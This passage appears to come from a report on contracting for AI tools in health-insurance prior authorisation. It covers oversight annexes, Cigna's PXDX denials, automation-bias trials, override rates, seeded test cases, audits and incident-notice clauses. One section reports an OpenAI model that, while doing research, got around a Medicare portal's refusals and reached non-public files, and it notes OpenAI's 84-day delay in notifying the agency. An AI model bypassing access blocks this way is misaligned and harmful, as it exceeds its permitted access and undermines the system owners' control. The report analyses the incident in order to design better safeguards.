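The supplier can make the choice easier by building separate switches for approvals and adverse recommendations. If the fault is in the adverse recommendations, the insurer turns off only those. The tool keeps approving 15,000 requests, and clinicians decide the other 5,000 from the notes, somewhat more slowly than before. If the fault is in the approvals, the insurer needs the list of treatments for which it can suspend authorisation, and a reserve of outside reviewers.

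The contract should let the medical director use either switch without the supplier's agreement, and the insurer should not have to pay for requests the tool didn't process while it was off. GSA's March draft gave the government a legal right, as well as a technical means, to suspend use of the system until the contractor had dealt with performance problems.

### Filling in Annex F

The model clauses leave the practical details of oversight to Annex F, which consists of a heading and an instruction to describe the supplier's measures. The paragraph that refers to the annex is optional, so a buyer can delete it and the annex.

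The procurement law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells (2025) argues in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the model clauses offer little more than a structured list of things to think about, and that the official commentary barely helps. He had made the same complaint about the 2023 version. He called its Annex F "entirely undefined", though he found the description of human oversight in Article 7 of some use. He expected buyers to fill the gap by citing technical standards, negotiating with suppliers, or asking bidders to propose their own terms, all of which leave the buyer following rules that others wrote. He thought the few buyers skilled enough to fill in the annexes themselves would hardly need the template. He wants a library of worked options for each annex.

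IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* is more favourable, and describes the clauses as already "a library of clauses" that private companies can use against specific risks. But Sanchez-Graells seems to be right about the blank Annex F. A border camera and a benefits tool need different oversight, so no single answer would suit both, but most of the choices are about workflow and the template could easily have set out two or three versions of each as examples.

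For the insurer, a completed annex might look like this.

| Element | Supplier | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Trains reviewers on the tool's known errors; sends a notice with each relevant update | Assigns licensed clinicians; keeps a list of the fields in which each may refuse |
| Information | Links reasons to pages; lists unread documents; hides the recommendation in agreed categories | Obtains the medical notes; lets reviewers telephone the treating doctor |
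| Timing | Blocks any adverse outcome without a reviewer's login | Decides before the deadline; samples 150 approvals a month |
| Time | Shows the number of cases waiting and the average time spent | Provides 12 minutes a case and no more than 35 cases a day |
| Authority | Makes agreeing and overruling equally quick | Sets no agreement targets; requires a second signature in both directions or neither |
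| Record | Saves the input, model version, settings and steps; exports them on request | Requires a reason in every case; sets a retention period that outlasts appeals and lawsuits |
| Explanation | Saves the rule, pages and missing items behind each recommendation | Answers the patient |
| Stop | Provides separate switches for approvals and adverse recommendations | Names who may use them; keeps outside reviewers on call |

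The template's instruction covers only the left-hand column, so the parties have to change the heading or put the customer's duties in a separate annex. They should also provide for failures in one column that make the duties in the other impossible to carry out. If the links to the medical record stop working, the clinicians can't do the review the insurer has promised, however many of them there are. The simplest rule is that the tool issues no adverse recommendation while any feature in the supplier's column is out of order, and that the supplier pays for the extra reviewing time because the failure is its fault.

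## Testing whether the human review is real

A completed annex sets out what the insurer's clinicians should do with each adverse recommendation, but a signature on every denial doesn't show that they do it. Doctors at the American insurer Cigna had signed hundreds of thousands of denials when reporters obtained its internal records.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a system that Cigna calls PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for particular illnesses. Software compares each bill with the list and flags mismatches, and a Cigna doctor signs the resulting denials in batches. According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which comes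 to about 100 hours in total.

One PXDX denial concerned a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. The test confirmed the vitamin D deficiency that his physician had suspected, but Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal a PXDX denial.

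Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, that its reviews take place after treatment and so don't deny anyone care, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors reject claims without examining them. The point about timing is fair, and it means the same practice would do more harm in prior authorisation, where a denial can stop the treatment. But Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, contradicted the company on whether doctors examine the claims, saying that PXDX cases are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse".

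Every month, Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. As ProPublica described them, the scorecards measured output and would not have shown how many denials were wrong.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In an order that the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025) dates to 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed all the plaintiffs' claims for benefits but let some plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he let those claims proceed because Cigna's own rules require a doctor to evaluate the need for care. If a company promises human review, a court may therefore compare its practice with that promise.

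Three other plaintiffs lost those claims too. The judge accepted Cigna's argument, supported by an affidavit, that they lacked standing to claim PXDX had denied their treatment (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX is an "algorithm" at all. If a contract requires review only of "AI" outputs, the supplier of a matching list could similarly argue that its tool isn't AI, so the insurer should define the tool by its effect on requests.

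The court has set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than four years after the report. One plaintiff withdrew on 12 August 2026, leaving two, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month the parties proposed a timetable in which their written arguments over whether the two can represent other patients would run until March 2027 (*Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)). When they proposed it, Cigna had already handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Cigna also faces a second class action over PXDX in Connecticut.

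### Experiments with current language models

Reviewers who open every file can still miss the tool's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each had 20 hours of training in using AI and checking its output. The doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half received sound advice throughout, while the others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

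Despite the training, the doctors with faulty advice averaged 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those with sound advice. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 points. Only half the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the gap on the faulty cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it compares bad advice with good advice, not with no advice. It was also small, and is still a preprint. But about 30 percent of the participants didn't consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, whereas the insurer's clinicians would see a recommendation in nearly every case.

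A change to the screen may help a little. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The researchers derived the case ratings from three other kinds of language model. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The insurer could ask its supplier for a similar signal, but it would not catch an error that all the models share, such as one caused by a missing letter that none of them received.

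*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result in work much like the insurer's. The cases were Los Angeles debt suits in which the borrower never responds and the court can rule for the debt buyer by default. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with at most ten minutes per case. Half had an assistant built on GPT-4.1, which recommended whether a case met each legal requirement and linked its reasons to quotations in the file. Those students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about a quarter less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but accepted some on questions that unaided students got right.

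The gains were largest where students would otherwise have searched many pages for one fact, so the insurer has reason to insist on page links. However, the students had an explicit checklist and more time than the court's own staff, who average about four minutes a case. The study also included few seriously defective cases, so it is weaker evidence about catching rare errors than about speed.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found a bias that checking individual files would miss. In their experiment, 528 people screened equally qualified job candidates of different races, choosing three of five in each round. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, they chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When simulated AI recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90 percent of the time. Some did so even when they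 thought the recommendations were poor. Each choice was defensible on its own because the candidates were equally qualified, so the discrimination was visible only in the totals.

### Whether adding a reviewer helps

In a well-known earlier experiment on automation bias, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent for inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent for very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated, so the figures do not transfer directly to a real tool, but they give reason to test senior clinicians too.

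Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues more generally that policies requiring human oversight legitimise flawed tools, because people can't do the checking that the policies assume. An insurer could easily use a review clause this way. Once the contract promises review by a clinician, managers may stop asking whether the tool is good enough to recommend denials at all.

Human reviewers can also perform worse than the AI they review. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 74 studies and found that, on average, people working with AI did no better than the better of the two alone, and often did worse. For example, in a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, doctors with a language model scored a median of 76 percent and doctors without one scored 74 percent,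 a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

Green's objection and the finding of Vaccaro and colleagues are reasons not to treat a reviewer's presence as proof of better decisions. Neither justifies letting the tool deny care alone, which California law forbids. Overall accuracy also gives wrong approvals and wrong denials the same weight, so a reviewer and tool together may be slightly less accurate but still better for patients if they make fewer wrong denials.

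The contract should therefore require the insurer to run a comparison before launch and every year after. The insurer takes, say, 200 old requests whose correct answers are settled. Some clinicians decide them from the notes alone, others decide them with the tool's recommendation, and the insurer counts the wrong denials each group lets through. If the clinicians who see the recommendation let more through, the supplier should hide the recommendation or stop producing it for those treatments. If both groups let many through, the fault may lie in the coverage rules or the records. The comparison is repeated every year because clinicians' skills can fade. Medical Economics reports that this has already happened to endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies.

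Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalysed the same 74 studies and found tentatively better results where participants received feedback on outcomes. AI explanations were associated with gains when people also got feedback, and with losses when they didn't. These are comparisons across studies, not experiments on feedback itself, but telling a clinician that an appeal reversed her denial takes the insurer little effort, and many reviewers are probably never told.

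### Time per case

Measuring time per case is enough to expose a process like Cigna's. Above a minimum, time is a weak sign of quality. For example, the law students who used the assistant were faster and more accurate.

Reviewers could meet the contract's required 12-minute average while spending only one minute on each of thousands of denials. The customer should also report how many denials took less than, say, three minutes, and someone should read a few of them. Some will be fine, such as the denial of a request that duplicates one decided the day before.

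Reviewers can inflate their recorded review time by leaving a file open unread, or by opening six at once so that each minute counts six times. The insurer can detect both by comparing the log with the hours its clinicians worked. If the log shows 1,000 hours of review in a month when they were on duty for 600, it includes minutes that were counted more than once or when nobody was there. Managers can also keep quick denials out of the statistics by calling them "administrative closures". The measure should therefore cover every request that ended with less care than the doctor ordered, however it is labeled.

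### What the override rate shows

The override rate is the share of the tool's recommendations that reviewers reverse. Suppose 400 (8 percent) of the insurer's 5,000 monthly adverse recommendations are wrong. If clinicians catch 60 percent of these errors, they overturn 240 recommendations, an override rate of 4.8 percent.

The calculation is more useful in reverse, starting from the override rate the insurer observes. If that rate is 1 percent, its clinicians overturned 50 recommendations. Even if all 50 were errors, the clinicians caught only 12.5 percent of the 400 errors, and 350 patients still received a wrong denial or reduction. The number of missed errors could be higher, because clinicians sometimes overrule the tool when it is right. In general, the share of errors caught can't exceed the override rate divided by the tool's error rate.

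| Override rate | Overrides a month | Most errors caught if 2% of recommendations are wrong (100) | Most errors caught if 8% are wrong (400) | Fewest wrong denials left at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 50% | 12.5% | 350 |
| 2% | 100 | 100% | 25% | 300 |
| 4.8% | 240 | 100%, with at least 140 mistaken overrides | 60% | 160 |

The clinicians uphold 4,900 of 5,000 recommendations, which puts the insurer in the second row. The insurer needs an independent estimate of the tool's error rate to know which column applies.

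Worledge and colleagues sampled 92 requests for default judgment filed by debt buyers in the Los Angeles court and found six with defects serious enough to prevent a judgment. The court had rejected none of the 92. Someone who knew only the rejection rate might have concluded that the requests had no serious defects.

An override target is easy to meet dishonestly. A manager who needs a 5 percent override rate can encourage clinicians to approve low-cost requests on the last day of the month, or count it as an override when the tool recommends cutting twelve sessions to six and the clinician cuts them to eight. The rate also rises if the tool makes more blatant mistakes, since clinicians catch those easily. If the supplier halves the tool's errors, the rate will fall from 4.8 percent to 2.4 percent even though clinicians are just as careful. The contract should use the rate only to trigger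 an inquiry, for example when it falls below 2 percent, rises above 10 percent, or changes suddenly.

### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case with an AI recommendation known to be wrong, placed among ordinary cases to see whether reviewers catch the error. The insurer planted the errors, so it knows how many there were.

Suppose it plants 100 cases in a month and the clinicians catch 60. The catch rate is 60 percent, but because of chance, the 95 percent interval runs from about 50 to 69 percent. With only 25 seeded cases and 15 caught, it would run from about 41 to 77 percent. With 400 cases and the same catch rate, it would narrow to between 55 and 65 percent, but the reviews would take four times as much of the clinicians' time as 100 cases would.

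The contract's threshold should account for these intervals. If the contract requires a catch rate of 80 percent, a result of 60 out of 100 clearly fails. A result of 74 has an interval of roughly 65 to 82 percent, so the clinicians might be meeting the standard but have been unlucky. The parties can avoid an argument by agreeing that a result below 80 triggers another round and that two such results in a row count as a failure. An insurer that has never measured its catch rate should run the test for a few months before it promises one.

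Each clinician sees too few test cases to be judged individually. With 100 cases spread over eight clinicians, each sees about 12, and a clinician who catches seven of 12 could have a true catch rate anywhere from 32 to 81 percent. Using such scores for discipline would be unfair and would give staff a reason to cheat.

The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones. The insurer can use old denials that an appeal or an outside reviewer overturned, as happened to van Terheyden, but patients noticed and fought those errors. It should also include errors that a second reviewer found in files nobody appealed, such as an unread scan or a rule applied to the wrong diagnosis. Errors should be about as rare in the test as they are in real cases. Half the cases in the two trials with ChatGPT contained errors, whereas adding 100 planted cases to 5,000 real ones would raise the share of wrong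 recommendations only from 8 to about 10 percent.

Anyone who wants a good score can choose obvious errors, plant them in a quiet week, or warn colleagues about an odd-looking file. Reviewers can often recognise test files by details such as a strange member number or a patient with no history before March. The supplier could also write software that recognises test records and displays a warning only on those. The insurer's quality team should therefore choose the cases and keep the list from the reviewers, their managers and the supplier. Clinicians should know that seeded cases exist, and the insurer should tell them the result soon after each one.

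### Keeping seeded cases away from patients

Changing the recommendation on a live request would be wrong, because a clinician who missed the planted error would deny someone treatment. Test cases should be copies of closed files with identifying details replaced, under member numbers for which the system can't send letters, make payments or contact a doctor's office. Before each round, the insurer should deliberately deny one test case and check that the system sends nothing outside the company.

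The review clause lets clinicians telephone the treating doctor, which makes it harder to test them with seeded files. If a file shows the doctor's real number, a busy surgery may get a call about a patient it treated two years ago, while a dead number would reveal the test. The file could instead list a number for someone on the quality team, who would end the test and record what the clinician wanted to ask. Making that call should count in the clinician's favour.

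Seeded cases also use time that real patients need. At 12 minutes each, 100 seeded cases a month take 20 hours, and the eight clinicians' 1,000 hours are already full. The insurer has to add those hours to its staffing, keep seeded cases out of the urgent queue, and stop planting them when real requests are close to their deadlines. It should exclude seeded cases from the statistics it gives regulators. The supplier must not use them to train or adjust the tool, because the tool could learn from recommendations the insurer knows are wrong.

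If clinicians miss seven of ten planted errors involving unread scans, they have probably missed real ones too, and patients may have been harmed. The insurer should then reopen recent denials with unread scans and reverse those that were wrong, without waiting for an appeal.

### Second review of a sample

To find the tool's real error rate, the insurer needs other clinicians to decide some of the same cases afresh. For example, a computer could pick 200 upheld denials at random each month and send them to clinicians outside the team, who would see the doctor's request and the medical record but not the tool's recommendation or the first decision.

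If the first reviewers catch 240 of the 400 errors, 160 remain among the 4,760 upheld recommendations (3.4 percent), and a month's sample of 200 files should contain about seven of them. If they catch only 50, 350 remain among 4,950 (7.1 percent), and the sample should contain about 14. One month's sample can't reliably distinguish these two cases. A quarter's sample of 600 files gives likely ranges of about 2 to 5 percent and 5 to 9 percent, which is enough to act on.

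The insurer can then calculate its catch rate without seeded cases. Clinicians corrected 240 errors and an estimated 160 got through, so they caught 240 of 400, or 60 percent. The insurer also needs to check a sample of the overrides, because mistaken ones don't count as corrected errors.

Competent reviewers will sometimes disagree. In a study by Worledge and colleagues, trained assistants checked court files against detailed instructions, and two assistants agreed on 88 to 100 percent of files, depending on the requirement. The researchers added a third opinion and took the majority. Medical necessity leaves more room for judgement than a missing signature, so the contract should send disagreements to a third clinician rather than count each one as an error. Otherwise, the insurer will dismiss the findings as differences of opinion.

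The insurer can bias a second review by showing the second reviewer the first decision, by choosing consultants who depend on its business, or by leaving out denials under appeal, which may be the worst ones. Selecting cases at random from the full log addresses the omissions, and using clinicians both parties have approved helps with the choice of consultants.

A file-by-file review would miss the pattern that Wilson and colleagues found, so the insurer should also compare denial rates for similar requests by patients' race, language and type of clinic, where the law allows. The second reviewers can use any gaps to decide where to look, though a gap doesn't prove bias, because patients may differ in ways the comparison misses.

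The number of successful appeals is a poor substitute for any of this, because few patients appeal. Cigna expected 5 percent of its patients to appeal a denial. At that rate, an insurer would receive eight appeals from 160 wrong denials and about 18 from 350. A manager could easily mistake either number for a sign that few denials are wrong.

At 12 minutes a file, the second reviews take 40 hours a month. The seeded cases bring the total to 60 hours, about half a clinician's time. If a clinician costs $20,000 a month, that is roughly $10,000 a month, or about $2 for each of the 5,000 adverse recommendations.

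> Each month the customer must place at least 100 seeded cases among adverse recommendations and have 200 randomly chosen upheld denials independently reviewed a second time. Within ten working days it must give the supplier the results, the override rate and the distribution of review times, without naming reviewers.

The supplier needs these figures because it is the party that can correct the tool. Leaving out the names protects the clinicians and removes one of the insurer's reasons to refuse.

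### Logs and audit rights

All these measures depend on the logs, which can be complete and still misleading. If the supplier's screen loads every document as soon as a file opens, the log will record that the clinician opened all of them. The log should distinguish pages displayed from pages loaded. It should also record whether the tool had any part in a request. The three plaintiffs against Cigna lost claims over whether PXDX had handled their cases, and a patient shouldn't have to rely on an affidavit from the insurer to find that out.

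The European Commission's model clauses for high-risk AI include an optional paragraph that gives the buyer real-time access to the logs. The insurer should include it in the contract, so that the supplier can't alter the logs before the insurer has them. The insurer could also alter its own copy, so each party should keep one that neither can edit.

Article 20 of the clauses lets the buyer conduct an audit once per calendar year, or in relation to a "Substantial Modification" of the system, and use an independent auditor. The supplier must cooperate, make its staff available for interviews and give access to its premises. The buyer pays the auditor and a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit reveals a breach.

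One audit a year is too few for this workflow. The insurer handles 60,000 adverse recommendations a year. If 8 percent are wrong and clinicians overrule only 1 percent, the insurer issues at least 4,200 wrong denials or reductions between one audit and the next. The exception for modifications covers only changes that the supplier's initial assessment did not foresee and that affect compliance with the clauses or alter the system's purpose. A routine update that makes the tool flag 30 percent of requests instead of 25 might not qualify. The insurer should name its own triggers for an extra audit, such as a failed round of seeded cases or a jump in adverse recommendations.

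Article 20 also requires the supplier to provide, on first request, all information necessary to demonstrate compliance, and this duty has no annual limit. A buyer can use it to get monthly data on the tool, but not to check the reviewers, because Article 20 covers only the supplier's compliance. A city that adopts the clauses unchanged can inspect its supplier's offices, but the clauses give nobody the right to inspect the offices where the city's own staff confirm the denials.

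The supplier is an awkward choice to fill that gap. It may want to know that the reviews are real, since a scandal would damage its product too, but it also wants the customer to renew. The customer won't want the supplier reading its personnel data. An independent auditor could examine the customer's reviews and give only the conclusions to the supplier and, if the parties agree, to the insurance regulator.

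If the date of an annual audit is known, an insurer can hire temporary reviewers just for that month. The auditor should therefore choose which months to examine after they have ended, draw files from the complete log instead of accepting the insurer's selection, and compare reported review time with the payroll. The auditor should also watch a clinician work for an hour. A clinician who has to search for the override button probably hasn't used it much.

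## Writing the incident cooperation clause

Seeded cases, second reviews and audits will sometimes show that patients have received wrong denials. The insurer then needs logs, technical answers and quick changes from a supplier that may already be worried about a lawsuit.

Suppose the supplier moves the insurer's tool to a new version of the developer's model on day 0. The new version overlooks treatment that doctors have recorded on scanned forms. Over the next nine days it wrongly marks 300 requests as not medically necessary. On day 9 a clinician sees her third file in which the tool has missed six weeks of physiotherapy described in the notes, and she tells the medical director. By then clinicians have denied or reduced 210 of the 300 requests, overruled the tool on 30, and not yet reviewed the other 60.

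### What counts as an incident

Much of the ready-made wording for incident clauses comes from cybersecurity. GSA's March 2026 draft took its definition of an incident from a federal information security law. The definition covers events that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and violations of law or of security and acceptable use policies. A denial that the tool issued by itself might meet this definition in California, as a violation of law. The 300 wrong recommendations probably would not meet it, because clinicians made the decisions, nobody broke in, and no data leaked.

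The final GSA clause is narrower still. Its reporting duty covers incidents affecting the LLM that "may affect the confidentiality, integrity, or availability of Government Data" (quoted in Mondaq). An agency could argue that a false statement of "no record of physiotherapy" damages the integrity of its data, but few contractors would report one on that basis.

The rules on model changes fit the insurer's problem better. GSA's March draft required notice within seven days of identifying a change that materially worsened the performance or truthfulness of the system's output. The insurer's update would qualify. But if the supplier identified the fault on day 9 and took all seven days to give notice, a tool still running would produce another 233 wrong recommendations in that time.

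The European Commission's model clauses require the supplier to act when it has reason to think the system does not conform to the contract. Whether 300 errors amount to non-conformity depends on the accuracy level the buyer wrote into an annex. The insurer's tool handles about 6,000 requests in nine days. If it normally gets 98 percent of them right, the faulty update lowers its accuracy to 93 percent, which would still meet a 90 percent requirement in the annex.

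The insurer needs a definition that starts from what can happen to a patient:

> An incident is any of the following, whether or not anyone has been harmed:
> - an adverse decision that the patient's record does not support, if the tool contributed to it;
> - a step by the tool that the decision schedule does not allow;
> - a change of more than three percentage points over three days in the share of requests that the tool recommends denying or reducing;
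> - unauthorised access to the tool, its data or either party's systems, including by another AI system;
> - an error that a reviewer caught in time, if it could have caused serious injury or has occurred three times in a week.

The last item covers near misses. Without its two conditions, every correct override would count as an incident, and the supplier might receive 240 notices a month and soon stop reading them. Isolated errors still matter, so the parties can put them in a monthly report, along with single unsupported denials that did no serious harm. GSA's March draft similarly included a channel for the government to report operational concerns "without requiring incident classification".

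Only the item on the share of adverse recommendations can reveal a wrong decision before anybody has spotted a wrong answer. The tool handles about 2,000 requests in three days, and over that many requests chance alone will rarely move a share of 25 percent by more than two points. The faulty update moves it to 30 percent, so an automatic alert would fire after about three days and 100 wrong recommendations, instead of 300. The share can also move for other reasons, such as a new coverage rule or a seasonal illness, so the alert should start an inquiry without presuming that the tool is at fault.

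### Who tells whom, and how fast

Either side may notice a problem first. The clinician noticed this one, but a supplier engineer might have noticed it on day 2 while checking another customer's complaint.

> Each party must telephone the other's named contact within 24 hours after any of its staff or subcontractors has reason to suspect an incident, and must send a written account within 72 hours. It must not delay either notice to finish an investigation. It must then send daily updates until both parties agree that the incident is over.

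In a reporting deadline, the event that starts the clock matters as much as the number of hours. According to MeriTalk, the final GSA clause gives the contractor 72 hours from discovery to report a security incident, but 72 hours from "actual knowledge" to report a material violation of the clause. A company that does not look closely at its own logs can go a long time without actual knowledge. A "reason to suspect" trigger is harder to avoid, but it produces more false alarms.

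Suppliers usually prefer 72 hours, and one good reason is that a hurried notice may be wrong. But the faulty update produces about 33 wrong recommendations a day, so a supplier that knew of the fault and waited the full 72 hours would let about 100 more through, compared with about 33 if it waited 24 hours. A phone call saying only "something may be wrong with the version we installed on Monday" is enough for the medical director to turn off adverse recommendations.

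The available texts differ widely on all of this:

| Text | What starts the duty | Who tells whom | Deadline | How long records last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Confirmed or suspected security incident | Contractor or service provider tells the contracting officer and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA | 72 hours from discovery, then daily updates | At least 90 days |
| GSA final clause | Incident affecting the LLM that may affect government data | Contractor tells the contracting officer and CISA | 72 hours from discovery, then daily updates | 90 days |
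| EU model clauses for high-risk AI | Supplier has reason to think the system does not conform | Supplier tells the buyer | Correction "immediately"; no deadline for the notice | Length of the contract, then handover |
| AI Act, Articles 26 and 73 | Serious incident | Deployer tells the provider, then the authority; provider reports to the authority | Deployer: immediately. Provider: 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 in the widest cases | At least six months |
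| GDPR, Article 33 | Personal data breach | Processor tells the controller; controller tells the regulator | Processor: without undue delay. Controller: 72 hours where feasible | No period for logs |
| DORA, Article 30 | ICT incident related to the service | Left to the contract | None in the article | None in the article |

Jenner & Block confirm that GSA kept its 72-hour, daily-update and 90-day requirements in the June revision, and Legal 500's summary of the final clause lists all three. The June text also added a separate duty, described in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), to tell the contracting officer within 72 hours of any known failure by a company in the supply chain to follow the clause. The insurer could borrow this duty, since its supplier may learn of a fault from the developer before the fault affects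 any patient.

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to public authorities. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report it as soon as it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that harms people across several EU countries. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

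Article 26 requires the customer, as deployer, to inform the provider immediately when it identifies a serious incident, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The supplier's 15 days can run from when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a customer that waits a week to tell its supplier may use up almost half of them. These duties will begin with the rest of the high-risk rules, in December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, so until then a European customer must get them by contract.

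Article 33(2) of the GDPR requires a processor to notify the controller "without undue delay" after becoming aware of a personal data breach, but it doesn't set a number of hours. The controller's own 72-hour deadline generally starts when the processor notifies it, according to guidance from the European data protection authorities. A slow processor therefore doesn't make the controller miss its deadline, but the people whose data leaked stay uninformed for longer, which is a good reason to set the processor's limit at 24 hours. A personal data breach also requires a breach of security, so Article 33 doesn't cover a wrong recommendation when there was no such breach.

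### The Medicare portal in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI model was looking up public spending on medicines for the company's own research when a statistics portal refused some of its requests. The portal belonged to Services Australia, the agency that delivers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the model got around the blocks and reached non-public files as well as public ones. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

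The model gained access on 18 June. OpenAI had logged the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the model gained access, by emailing a public inbox that staff checked once a day. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on press reports, Services Australia read the email on 11 September, informed the country's cybersecurity agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

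A 72-hour deadline running from discovery would have required notice by 15 August, 26 days earlier than the email. It would not have shortened the first 55 days, when OpenAI did not know what its model had done. OpenAI found the access only because it reviewed its models' earlier activity after a different incident in July. To shorten the delay before discovery, a contract would need to require active checks for incidents, for example a weekly review of logs for cases where an action was refused and the model went ahead anyway.

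A deadline for the sender also would not have fixed the delay at the agency, which asked its first questions 12 days after the email. Naming a contact with a telephone number and requiring the recipient to acknowledge the notice would have helped.

Bot Mutiny also reports OpenAI's explanation that it intended to send a detailed account once its investigation was complete. OpenAI has conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Its reason for waiting was ordinary, and other companies will find it just as persuasive, which is why the insurer's clause expressly forbids delaying notice to finish an investigation.

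OpenAI and Services Australia seem to have had no contract for this work. Press accounts describe the model's task as OpenAI's own research or evaluation, and Information Age mentions no agreement with the agency. Even if the agency had bought another OpenAI product, a clause limited to that product would not have applied. The insurer's definition therefore includes unauthorised access to either party's systems by another AI system, whatever that system was doing at the time. The insurer's supplier can promise this for the systems it runs, but the developer's systems would need a separate promise.

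An organisation without a contract with the company involved depends on legislation or the company's goodwill. The Australian government set up a taskforce to review how it responds to such incidents, and the taskforce's findings will inform planned AI legislation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

### What the parties must preserve

> For every request, the parties must keep the input, the tool's output, the model version and settings, and the reviewer's record for at least two years. Once either party gives notice of an incident, neither may delete or alter anything related to it until both agree in writing.

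The GSA clause's 90-day retention period would be too short for a health insurer. US Department of Labor rules require employers' health plans to give members at least 180 days to appeal after they receive a denial, and the Affordable Care Act applies the same rule to most plans that people buy for themselves. An insurer that discovered the incident on day 9 could delete its records on day 99, but a patient whose denial letter arrived on day 12 could appeal until day 192. For the last three months of that period, the records needed to reconstruct the decision might no longer exist.

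GSA's March draft required contractors to preserve logs and other traces for 90 days after a security incident to support law enforcement investigations, so the same period may not suit appeals. The requirement also applies only after an incident, so it does not protect the records of a wrong denial that nobody has yet recognised as wrong.

Even the AI Act's six months can be slightly too short. Suppose the tool makes a recommendation on 1 March, the clinician decides a few days later, and the letter arrives on 10 March. The six months, counted from the recommendation, end on 1 September, but the patient's 180 days, counted from the letter's arrival, end on 6 September.

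Her case may also continue after the appeal. The plan normally has 30 days to decide an appeal about care she has not yet received. She then usually has at least four months to ask for an outside review, and the reviewer may take up to 45 days. With the first 180 days, that makes a little over a year. Two years allows for this and for some lawsuits, though the insurer's lawyers may want longer.

The objection to long retention is that stored medical data can be stolen. The insurer already has to keep the medical record, so the parties can limit the added risk by having the supplier store only the technical details under a request number, while the insurer holds the documents.

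The old version of the model is also evidence, because the supplier can find the 300 requests only by running all 6,000 since the update through it and listing those where the two versions disagree. GSA's March draft required contractors to make reasonable efforts to provide 30 days' access to a major new version, and 15 days' to a minor one, before withdrawing the old one. That lets a customer compare the versions before switching, but the insurer discovered its problem nine days after the switch. The insurer's contract should require the supplier to keep the previous version available for 60 days after each update.

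The list produced by running the old version again will include some requests that the update never affected, because the model's answers vary, and it will omit errors that both versions make. Clinicians still have to read the files on the list, but without it they might have to reread all 1,800 adverse recommendations made since the update. At 12 minutes each, that would take 360 hours, almost a month's work for three clinicians.

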